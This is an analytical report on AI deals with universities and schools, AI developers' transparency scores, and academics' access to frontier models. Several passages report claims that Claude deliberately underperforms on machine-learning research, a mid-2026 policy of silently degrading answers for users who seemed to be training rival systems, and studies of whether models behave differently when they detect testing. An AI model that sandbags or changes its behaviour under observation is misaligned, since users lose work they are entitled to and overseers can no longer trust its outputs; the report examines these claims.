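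Cal State renewed its OpenAI contract anyway, for $13 million a year over three years, according to EdSource's *California State University renews controversial systemwide contract with OpenAI*. The new price is about 15% more per year than before and works out to some $24 a year for each student and employee. Two professors at Chico State defended the deal, saying that some students would otherwise have only the limited free version and that ChatGPT Edu keeps research and personal data safer. *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026) reported that students at San Diego State were still calling for the contract's cancellation in October.

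In November the University of California, the state's other big public system, bought ChatGPT Edu for all its students and faculty for $1.2 million a year. Cal State pays nearly eleven times as much, though it is far from eleven times as large. The two contracts may differ in what they include. If they don't, OpenAI probably wanted the University of California's students more than its money, and Cal State has a good reason to renegotiate. University of California professors warned that the purchase could signal an "endorsement" of AI use "in all courses", according to The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026).

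Cal State's professors still decide whether and how to use AI in their own courses, which is probably the strongest protection for independent teaching. Some have built ChatGPT into their courses, some ban it, and many have gone back to handwritten exams. The faculty union wants a contractual right to opt out of new classroom technology. One of its negotiators said it was harder to discourage students from using AI when "our bosses are lined up against us too". The official training can't have had much influence, because only 0.7% of students and 16% of faculty had completed it by April.

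Both sides cite the university's survey of more than 94,000 students and employees. Sixty-four percent said AI had a positive effect on their learning experience, while 52% of faculty said it had a negative effect on their teaching. Neither figure is a good measure of OpenAI's influence, because students would have used chatbots even without the contract.

### Google's terms for schools

Google's Chrome operating system was on 58% of the laptops and tablets shipped to US schools last year, according to Ámbito's *Empleados de Google cuestionan la expansión de la IA en las escuelas*. Many of those schools also run their lessons through Google Classroom.

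In August 2026 Google turned on its Gemini chatbot in Classroom for students of all ages, at schools that already allowed its AI tools. According to Education Week (2026), Google had announced the plan in June, and administrators could turn the feature off. But several administrators learned of the change only after it happened, according to Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. Google had earlier promised to keep Gemini off for teenagers until administrators turned it on. It could argue that these schools had already approved Gemini, but they had not approved its use in Classroom.

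Soon afterwards New York City banned AI tools for students up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles banned generative AI for all students on school devices, both for a year. On 3 November Google reversed the default. From early 2027, Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Google Search will be off in school accounts until an administrator turns them on, and the settings can differ by grade. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) explains that Search will come only with AI features, so a school that wants no AI will have no Google Search. Some reports said this condition also covered Google's document tools, but Google's statement lists only Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search.

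Google replied that the change gives schools "more choice, not less", because they can turn on each service separately (ETV Bharat, *Google Will Cut Off Search Access For Students*, 2026). That is true of Gemini but doubtful for Search, because a school that wants ordinary links without AI summaries must either accept the summaries or lose the links.

Google could almost certainly offer schools a version of search without AI summaries, since Fairfax County in Virginia built a browser extension that hides them and Los Angeles blocks them with an outside filter. Google's education chief, Chris Phillips, said that search and AI are "deeply integrated", which may be true of how Google finds and ranks pages. Senator Ed Markey asked the company to say by 30 November whether an AI-free search was technically possible, according to Avvenire's *Intelligenze artificiali in classe?* (2026). Two other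 senators had already sent nine questions, including why AI became the default on school devices, and Google's announcement didn't address them. Outsiders therefore know the rule but can't tell whether the reason for it is engineering cost or a wish to get children used to AI search.

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using its "search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI". More than 540 Google workers signed a petition against the policy, warning that it would probably drive schools away from Google altogether. In early December, parents from eight states filed a federal lawsuit to remove Gemini from Google's education products. New York has turned off the AI features in Search by a method it won't describe, according to Chalkbeat's *Can your child still access Google AI on school devices?* (2026).

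### Who decides how the tutor answers

A Google DeepMind researcher said in Chalkbeat's *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (2026) that developers normally train models to do the user's work. Students, however, have to do the work themselves to learn. Google's answer is Guided Learning, a mode that asks questions and breaks a problem into steps. Teachers can assign work through it and read students' chats, and students can't switch back to ordinary Gemini inside Classroom. Teachers will see much more of what students do there than of what they do with a chatbot at home.

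Google decides how many hints its AI gives a pupil before the answer, what it treats as homework, and which explanation it presents first when historians disagree. Textbook publishers make similar decisions, but a teacher can read the whole textbook before the pupils do, and it doesn't change halfway through the term.

Schools cannot control some of these settings. In January 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) found that administrators could not turn off potentially unsafe features of Gemini's school version, such as mental health support. The group rated this version "high risk", partly because it treated a sixth-grader and a high-school senior the same. It also found that the original version of Guided Learning would complete homework and essays. Google says the new version of Guided Learning is more rigorous and that teachers helped develop it. A published test by people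 outside Google, using real homework from several grades, would help show whether it is more rigorous.

Controls on school accounts have limited effect because most children can reach a chatbot on a phone. Common Sense Media found that 75% of children already use AI when they search for information (Education Week, 2026).

### How much bargaining power schools have

New York City has persuaded many other software companies to turn off their AI features. It refuses to buy from companies that don't follow its data and security policies, so vendors have a financial reason to cooperate. One of the city's technology officials called Google an "outlier".

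Google can hold out because replacing Classroom, Docs and the Chromebooks would take a district a long time. But it has attached its AI condition to Search, the easiest product to replace. The head of technology for the Los Angeles schools said the district could change its default search engine literally overnight, according to The Insider's *Школы Лос-Анджелеса с помощью плагинов отключили ИИ-ответы в поиске Google*. New York and Chicago are also discussing other search engines. If they switch and little goes wrong, Google's threat will look weaker to other districts.

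Small districts have no staff to build workarounds, but they can buy together. It's FOSS's *Schools That Say No to Google’s AI Will Be Saying Goodbye* describes a joint four-year contract that six German states, including Berlin and North Rhine-Westphalia, have for a school cloud that runs on open-source software. Schools can choose whether to use it, and the states required an open-source licence partly so that they could change providers later. The contract is for a cloud service, not an AI tutor, so it doesn't show that governments can get better terms for AI. Voluntary use and an easy way to change providers would still be worth demanding from an AI supplier.

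### Measuring an effect on teaching

The academy could find out fairly cheaply whether its training favours its funders. It can't train 400,000 teachers at once, so it could choose by lottery who goes first and compare them a year later with those still waiting. If the trained teachers used AI more but chose the same mix of products as the others, the training would have enlarged the companies' market without giving any of them an advantage over the rest. If they had shifted towards Microsoft's and OpenAI's products, the rule about using several companies' tools would not have kept the training neutral.

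Cal State had ChatGPT Edu for almost two years before the University of California bought it, so researchers could roughly compare the two systems to see whether students' opinions about AI, or about OpenAI in particular, changed faster at Cal State during that time. They could also compare syllabuses from before and after each contract to see whether courses added AI assignments and whether they still teach the case against using AI.

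## How much do closed developers disclose, compared with open research?

Closed developers publish a fair amount about what their models can do and how people may use them, but very little about how they made them. Releasing weights only partly closes this gap, because several large companies that do so keep nearly everything else secret. A few public projects release almost everything about how they made their models.

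The gap in disclosure matters most when something looks wrong. In November 2026 Pietro Schirano, who says he once worked for Anthropic on contract, complained on X that Claude tries to sabotage machine-learning research. Pearl reported in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (2026) that an Anthropic spokesman denied that the company degrades answers about AI research while the model is running. He said it had limited some research skills when it trained its Fable 5.2 model, including kernel work (writing the low-level code that runs on AI chips). Customers have no good way to check whether Anthropic degrades answers while the model is running.

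### What an outsider can check

Someone who wants to test Anthropic's explanation can ask Claude a few hundred research questions and compare its scores with those of other models. Low scores would confirm that Claude is weak at the task but wouldn't show why. The weights may lack the skill, as Anthropic says, or a filter or hidden instruction may degrade the answers users receive.

Outsiders can better test an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 because they can run it on their own machines, where DeepSeek can't add instructions or change anything between tests. If the weakness is still there, it must be in the weights. Outsiders still can't tell whether DeepSeek left out some relevant training data or discouraged good answers during post-training.

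Outsiders can investigate Apertus, a Swiss model, in more depth. A public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). An outsider can search the data for examples of the missing skill, and could in principle add some and retrain the model. Few universities have enough compute to retrain it, so in practice the data is more useful for suggesting why the skill is missing than for proving it.

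The table compares the three. The entries for Claude and DeepSeek are mostly based on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which examined Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

| | Claude (closed) | DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | Apertus (fully open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A few facts about how Anthropic collects it | Total size | Public |
| Training code | Secret | Secret | Public |
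| Compute | Nothing disclosed | Type of chips and length of the final run | Trained on Alps, a public supercomputer |
| Weights | Secret | Public | Public |
| Evaluations | Anthropic publishes capability and risk tests; outsiders can test the model through an app or API | DeepSeek published capability tests; outsiders can test their own copy | Outsiders can test their own copy and look for the test questions in the training data |
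| Failures | Anthropic can see many of them and decides what to report | DeepSeek can't see what people do with downloaded copies | The consortium can't see what people do with downloaded copies |

Openness doesn't reveal much about failures. Anthropic can study how people misuse Claude, but nobody has a full record of what people do with a model they have downloaded. Outsiders therefore collect reports of failures. The AI Incident Database, a public register, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The count includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and it would rise with heavier use even if the models were no worse.

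Fully open models are rare. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" requested by the Open Source Initiative, the body that defines open-source software.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most detailed measure of what AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published it three times since 2023. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its flagship model: 34 on the data, compute and other resources used to build it, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on how people use it and with what effects. A company gets a point for disclosing enough information, whatever that information shows, so reporting high carbon emissions earns the same credit as reporting low ones.

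For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

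| Company | Score out of 100 | Weights of the scored model | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Open | IBM |
| Writer | 72 | Closed | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Open | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 46 | Closed | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Closed | Google |
| Amazon | 39 | Closed | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 35 | Closed | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Open | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Open | Meta |
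| Alibaba | 26 | Open | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Closed | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Closed | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Closed | Index team |

Companies disclosed least about the basic properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They also scored low on how much people use their models (25%), on compute (26%) and on the models' impact (29%). Ten of the 13 disclosed nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use of training. Companies scored highest on protections for customers who build on a model (75%), rules on acceptable use (69%) and information about releases (69%).

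Companies' scores vary widely around a low average. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model. Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned three or fewer. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company cares about it. That conclusion probably understates the role of customer demand, because IBM sells to businesses that want to know what is in a model, while OpenAI sells largely to people who don't ask.

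The Index counts every question equally, which makes some comparisons misleading. Releasing a model's weights earns one point, and so does publishing the terms of use. Anthropic scores 14 points higher than DeepSeek largely because it publishes more about its policies and safety work, but a researcher who wants to study a model's internals can do much more with DeepSeek's. The Index also covers only companies, so Apertus has no score.

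### Has transparency really fallen?

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.7 before rounding down). This drop exaggerates how much individual companies changed.

The two editions covered different companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged 21.5, while the nine returning companies averaged 49.2:

(9 × 49.2 + 4 × 21.5) ÷ 13 = 40.7

The newcomers accounted for about half of the fall in the average, or more than eight points. Five of the 14 developers in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also dropped out.

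Of the nine developers that stayed in the index, IBM and Writer improved and seven got worse. Based on figures in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and the paper, the seven lost at most 102 points in total and IBM gained at least 10, so the average score across the nine fell by at most about 10 points. Meta (60 to 31) and Mistral (55 to 18) account for most of the loss.

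The questions changed too. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team rewrote, split or merged the rest. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but the new rules required it to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could easily have lost points.

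Companies also cooperated less. In 2025, 30% of those the team contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024. This lowers scores, because companies had used their 2024 reports to publish new information. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025. A company that stops answering questions has become less transparent, even if the effect on scores could be called an artefact of the method.

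Some of the decline is clearly real. AI21 Labs published its compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents late. The team could measure the rest of the decline properly by scoring the 2025 disclosures against the old questions.

The 2025 edition still appears to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results as recently as October 2026. The scores therefore describe models that most of these companies have since replaced.

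### Company reports and academic papers

With each new model, a frontier developer usually releases a long document full of test scores. The document can look like a scientific paper, but a good paper describes its methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and its authors declare any interests that might bias them. A journal editor who doesn't work for the authors also sends the paper to independent experts for review.

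Most company reports don't give enough detail about methods. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Index published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat them. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of risks when they released the model, and outsiders could repeat only IBM's.

None of the 13 adequately disclosed how many of the test questions were also in the training data. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of the problems on a 100-question test, but 20 of the questions were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It scores

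20 + 60% × 80 = 68

and looks better than an honest rival with 65. With a fully open model, anyone can search for the questions. With Claude or DeepSeek, people have to trust the company or write new questions.

The Index discloses its authors' interests. One of the project's leaders took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Another author helped write the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Readers can take these facts into account, though neither makes the scores wrong. Wan and colleagues later published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. Companies can also submit their work to peer review, as DeepSeek did with its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, eight months after the model's release.

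Academic practice often falls well short of these standards. Reviewers generally don't rerun a paper's experiments. In a 2015 project, researchers repeated 100 published psychology studies. Nearly all the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only about a third of the repeats did. Academics also compete for credit and patents, and may withhold findings for years before publishing. University research is therefore more useful as a model of what to disclose than as evidence that people will disclose it.

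### A proof that anyone can check

A closed company can still produce a completely open result. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

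Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and what came before. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the kernel with AI models, which are statistical and can make plausible mistakes. Errors or tricks would have to enter outside the kernel. For example, an author could define "Riemann hypothesis" as something trivial and prove that, or slip in an extra axiom that assumes the answer.

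The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge proved matched the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Dozens of people compiled the files themselves. Several independent checkers, some written in other programming languages, also accepted the proof, so a bug in one checker could not have let an error through. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct within a day.

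Anthropic's secrecy about Claude doesn't affect this, because someone who distrusts the company can download the files and check them. That is a stronger guarantee of correctness than peer review usually gives.

The files contain much less about how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. The announcement did not include which version of Claude he used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wrote that he steered the work and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In his note, he gives a timeline and credits Claude with a specific step, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Outsiders would need the prompts, the failed attempts and the amount of compute to judge how much Claude did by itself, or whether it could do something similar again. Investors might well want to know, since Anthropic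 went public that same week.

A correct proof doesn't always give people understanding. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all of the proof's arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and has drafted an explanation for other mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Those rules leave time for people to work out why the theorem is true, though they look slow for one that a computer has already checked.

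### A discovery with a hidden history

Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced a biological discovery that is much harder to assess. Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene and a row of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic called the system ART, and its function is unknown.

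About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 sequences, selected 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on the best 20. Anthropic said its researchers only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. They hadn't published the work, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with Claude. He said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that his work might have reached the model through its training data, or that people at Anthropic might have guided the search more than the announcement suggested. He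 thought the second explanation more plausible and did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

Mestre's complaint supports Anthropic's claim that the system exists, because he says he found the same thing. His claim to have found it first has decent support. The New York Times reviewed his messages and figures, and another scientist said that Mestre had been discussing the system with colleagues for years, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre has interests of his own, including a 2023 patent filing that lists him as a co-inventor.

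Outsiders can't determine how Claude reached its result. Anthropic's report did not give the exact prompts. One outside scientist noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. An expert can steer a search a good deal with a few well-chosen words. With a full set of prompts and agent logs, outsiders could see whether anyone did.

Anthropic did publish one unflattering result. It repeated the search ten times with the same opening prompt, and all ten searches missed the discovery, according to Exame's *Claude descobre ferramenta inédita para modificar o DNA* (2026). If each search had a 26% chance of success, ten misses in a row would happen only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true chance is probably below 26%.

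The ten misses are also weak evidence against Claude having learned of the system from Mestre's drafts. A model that had learned from them might have looked in the right place more often, and none of the ten searches examined that stretch of DNA. But the misses could equally be explained by a lucky first search or by human guidance that the repeats didn't have. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* is right that nobody has established that Anthropic used Mestre's work. An independent expert could check this by searching the training data for distinctive phrases from his drafts, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

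Anthropic also chose its own reviewer for the paper, the CRISPR gene-editing pioneer Feng Zhang, and published his comment that the finding was "genuinely intriguing". Zhang is as well qualified as anyone, but a journal editor might also have chosen a reviewer who would ask to see the logs.

### The case for keeping models closed

The strongest reason for secrecy applies to a model's weights. Anyone who has them can retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, releasing its weights helps criminals as well as the people who fix the flaws. A closed developer can watch for misuse and block the accounts responsible.

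How much protection this gives depends on how soon somebody else releases a similar model. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. That could be enough time for banks and hospitals to repair the most serious flaws, but the protection is temporary. The gap in a particular dangerous skill may be larger or smaller than the average.

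Theft of model weights is a related worry, because the thief gets a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, without the developer's safeguards. Developers have good reason not to publish detailed security plans, but eight of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed enough about their protections to earn the point for it. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this much detail weakens security little, if at all.

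Developers also withhold information to survive commercially. A rival that knew exactly how OpenAI chose and filtered its data could skip many expensive experiments. A company that discloses more than its competitors helps them and gets nothing in return, so even developers that would like more openness may wait for others to disclose first. A common disclosure rule would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covered.

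Other motives are harder to defend in public. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from saying what is in their training data, and that disclosing risks could expose them to more lawsuits. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Withholding this information may be legally sensible, but in these cases it protects the company from people who may have a legitimate claim against it.

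### What developers could disclose without releasing weights

Only one of the Index's 100 questions is about whether the company has released its weights. A developer that also refused to release its training code, describe its architecture in detail, let outsiders see its data or explain how to reproduce its model would lose five points in total and could still score 95. The company Writer, for example, scored 72 with a closed model.

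Frontier developers can fairly object that they have more to lose from disclosure. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, while one estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is $340 million. Competitors probably have less to learn from IBM than from OpenAI. The high scores of IBM and Writer show that a company can disclose this much and stay in business, but not that OpenAI could do so without losing more.

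The objection that disclosure helps rivals is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A rival could benefit from knowing the exact mix of training data, whereas the number of test questions in that data would be of almost no use to it but matters a lot to anyone interpreting the scores. Energy use and a dated list of changes to a model are also of little use to rivals but important to outside readers. If a developer publishes a whole test, later models may train on the questions, but it could release half of them and keep the rest for independent testers.

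Companies make scientific claims to impress people, and outsiders can check some of these claims without access to a model's weights. When Anthropic tested Claude's ability to design proteins, it worked with Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, and they released the protein sequences and the experimental data. Other scientists can make the same proteins and see whether they work. The equivalent disclosure for a claim about how independently an AI worked would be the prompts, the logs and a count of failed attempts.

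Anthropic could also publish a list of the skills it deliberately limits in each model. Telling customers that Fable 5.2 is worse at kernel work doesn't teach anyone how to restore the skill, and a researcher who knew in advance could use a different model for that work.

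## Can universities and public institutions still study or build frontier AI?

Universities can't currently build a frontier model, and existing publicly funded models are well behind the best commercial ones. Academics can still study frontier models, but mostly from the outside and on terms the developers set.

### What a study of a frontier model takes

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. The team could give it thousands of tasks, make some of them look like tests, and compare the answers. That requires an account, some money and the developer's permission. To explain the result, the team would also need the weights or the developer's help, and perhaps the data, code and thousands of chips to retrain the model. Both steps require people with the right expertise.

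Most universities can compare a model's answers. They can look inside only open-weight models and retrain only small ones.

### How much compute academics have

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers. Buying is often cheaper than renting, so the lack of a cloud budget is a smaller problem than it sounds. A machine with eight A100s, a common data-centre chip, cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Still, two-thirds of respondents rated their institution's computers three out of five or lower.

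The team recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so the sample may not be typical. Computing resources also vary a lot between universities. One American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 of Nvidia's much faster H100 chips.

There seems to be no newer survey of the computing resources available to academics. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on this one in November 2026. The nearest thing to an update is *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examined papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many uses) accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46. These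 figures include company papers, and they cover the GPUs a project used, not the number available to it. Only about 17% of papers gave a number of GPUs, and when the team compared 140 papers with their authors' own accounts, 46% of the authors said they had used more than they reported.

Four GPUs are enough to train some language models. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s, using more efficient methods, could reproduce Pythia-1B in 18 days. That open model has a billion weights and originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. A version with 6.9 billion weights would take the four A100s 170 days. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, nearly 100 times as many.

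There is also a divide between universities. Allen and Taufer report that yearly research spending at the best-funded US computing departments recently rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the poorest hardly changed. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of this research, made about 20% fewer new grants in 2025 with roughly the same total budget.

### What the shortage does to research

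Teams with more compute do somewhat better by the usual academic measures. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more total processing power produced papers with more citations, though the number of GPUs alone mattered only modestly. At ICLR, a conference that publishes its rejected submissions, accepted papers used more GPUs on average than rejected ones, but the two groups' GPU use overlapped almost entirely. A later study of language-processing papers, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), reached the conclusion stated in its title.

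Rich laboratories also have famous names and large networks, which attract citations regardless of their hardware, so these correlations are weak evidence of how much extra GPUs would help a poor one. Citations are also a weak measure of scrutiny, because we may learn very little about Claude from a much-cited paper about a small model.

Scientists now tend to use foundation models that are much smaller than the ones being built. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, traced how 522,248 papers across all sciences used foundation models, separating papers that used or adapted a model from those that only mentioned one. In 2015, the average model that scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average new model, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average adopted one. In every field, scientists typically used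 models that were at least three years old.

Trišović and colleagues suggest that cost and technical difficulty hold scientists back. That is plausible, but part of the gap reflects different needs. About half of the models being built were language models, while vision models, which are generally smaller, made up 62% of scientists' use. A biologist counting cells in a microscope image does not need a model with a trillion weights. The data end in 2024, and scientists have probably adopted large models much faster since then.

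Since 2019, 78% of the models researchers adopted have had open weights, which means they can be downloaded. But use of closed models grew faster between 2020 and 2023, by 423% a year compared with 24% for open ones.

### People on both sides of the divide

Academics still write most AI papers. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) classified about 127,000 AI preprints posted on arXiv from 2021 to 2025. By their adjusted estimate, 64% of the 2025 papers came from academic teams, 9% from companies and 28% from mixed teams.

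They also asked whether mixed teams were as common as one would expect if authors teamed up at random. Suppose 80% of authors are academics, 20% work for companies, and every paper has five authors. The chance that a random team includes both kinds is

1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.67

If only 28% of papers are mixed, the index is 0.28 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.42. Maganur and Kejriwal found index values mostly between 0.33 and 0.47 after they allowed for papers with unclear affiliations.

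They read this as a sign of a deepening institutional divide. The low level is weak evidence for that, because people tend to write with colleagues who work nearby, and an index for physicists and chemists would probably be well below one too. The trend is more informative, and it was roughly flat, so the divide is real but this study doesn't show it growing. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) suggests that it is growing, using a different sample. Among computer science papers that cite foundation models, the share with an industry author fell from 19% in 2018–2022 to 9% in 2023–2025.

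Companies have also hired many academics. The understanding was originally that they could keep publishing, but companies have published less as competition has grown, according to Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025). Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, worries that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. A professor who joins OpenAI may do better research there, but can no longer examine the company as an outsider.

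### Access on the developer's terms

Developers offer academics free accounts and credits, which are vouchers for using a model or renting computers. Anthropic, for example, has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten access programmes, six of them run by frontier developers. Of the ten, nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last, and seven reported nothing about whether recipients had used their access or what resulted from it.

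Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements and found only three, but was held up after winning a 25-seat workspace for a research team. University policy required a review even of free AI tools. For 18 days the review request received only an automatic ticket, and the university still had not replied when the paper came out. This is one case, with the author as the applicant, so it can't show how common the problem is. The university caused the delay here, but a developer can still count those 25 seats as access for science while the team waits for permission to start.

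Credits may also influence which models scientists study. Trišović and Sivaloganathan analysed 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025, comparing the funding each one acknowledged with the models it cited. Papers that acknowledged credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use open-weight models than otherwise similar papers. Papers with publicly funded authors were 5 points more likely to use them than papers with no identified funding. Donated hardware and supercomputer time were associated with slightly more use of open models, perhaps because a GPU can run any model, while credits can often be spent at only one company.

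The evidence on credits is thin. Only 940 papers acknowledged any. The difference halved when the researchers controlled for model size, and among papers with complete data on authors' countries it shrank to 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the difference also follows by definition, since a scientist with OpenAI credits will naturally use OpenAI's models. The researchers themselves declare OpenAI credits and Microsoft funding. If that biased them, it was probably in favor of credits.

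Their methods show how far the dependence has gone. They used OpenAI models to sort the papers, as did Hao and colleagues and Maganur and Kejriwal. If OpenAI withdrew those models, nobody could exactly repeat these three studies of academic AI research.

The developer also decides what the model does for researchers who have access. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic had a policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers for users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. While it applied, an academic training a small model on Claude's answers might have looked like a competitor and unknowingly published results from a deliberately weakened model.

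Governments can cut off access too. In June 2026, the US used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 for domestic reasons, but Leicht (2026) points out in *The Moonshot* that users in allied countries lost the model as well. A European team halfway through a study would have had to stop or start again with another model.

### Does dependence change the findings?

Some evidence links funding to researchers' choice of model, but none of these studies tested whether funding changes what researchers conclude. Trišović and Sivaloganathan recorded which models each paper used, but not whether it praised or criticised them. Anthropic's abandoned policy could have distorted results, but nobody has identified a paper that it affected.

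Medical researchers look for sponsorship bias by comparing drug trials funded by the manufacturer with independent trials of the same drug. A similar study could compare safety tests of a single AI model by teams that received free access and teams that paid. If the teams with free access reported fewer faults, that would be a warning sign, though researchers who already favor the developer may be more likely to apply for free access. A list of rejected applications would help distinguish between these explanations, but only the developers have one.

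The larger effect may be on studies that never happen, because a researcher who needs next year's credits could decide not to look into an awkward subject. Comparing published papers would not reveal this. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest that universities require researchers to disclose free compute and model access as they do other conflicts of interest. Disclosure would take little effort and would make published papers much easier to compare.

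### Public computing and public models

The main American alternative is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run NAIRR permanently. The award pays for coordination, a website, training and support, so it understates the value of the computing NAIRR provides.

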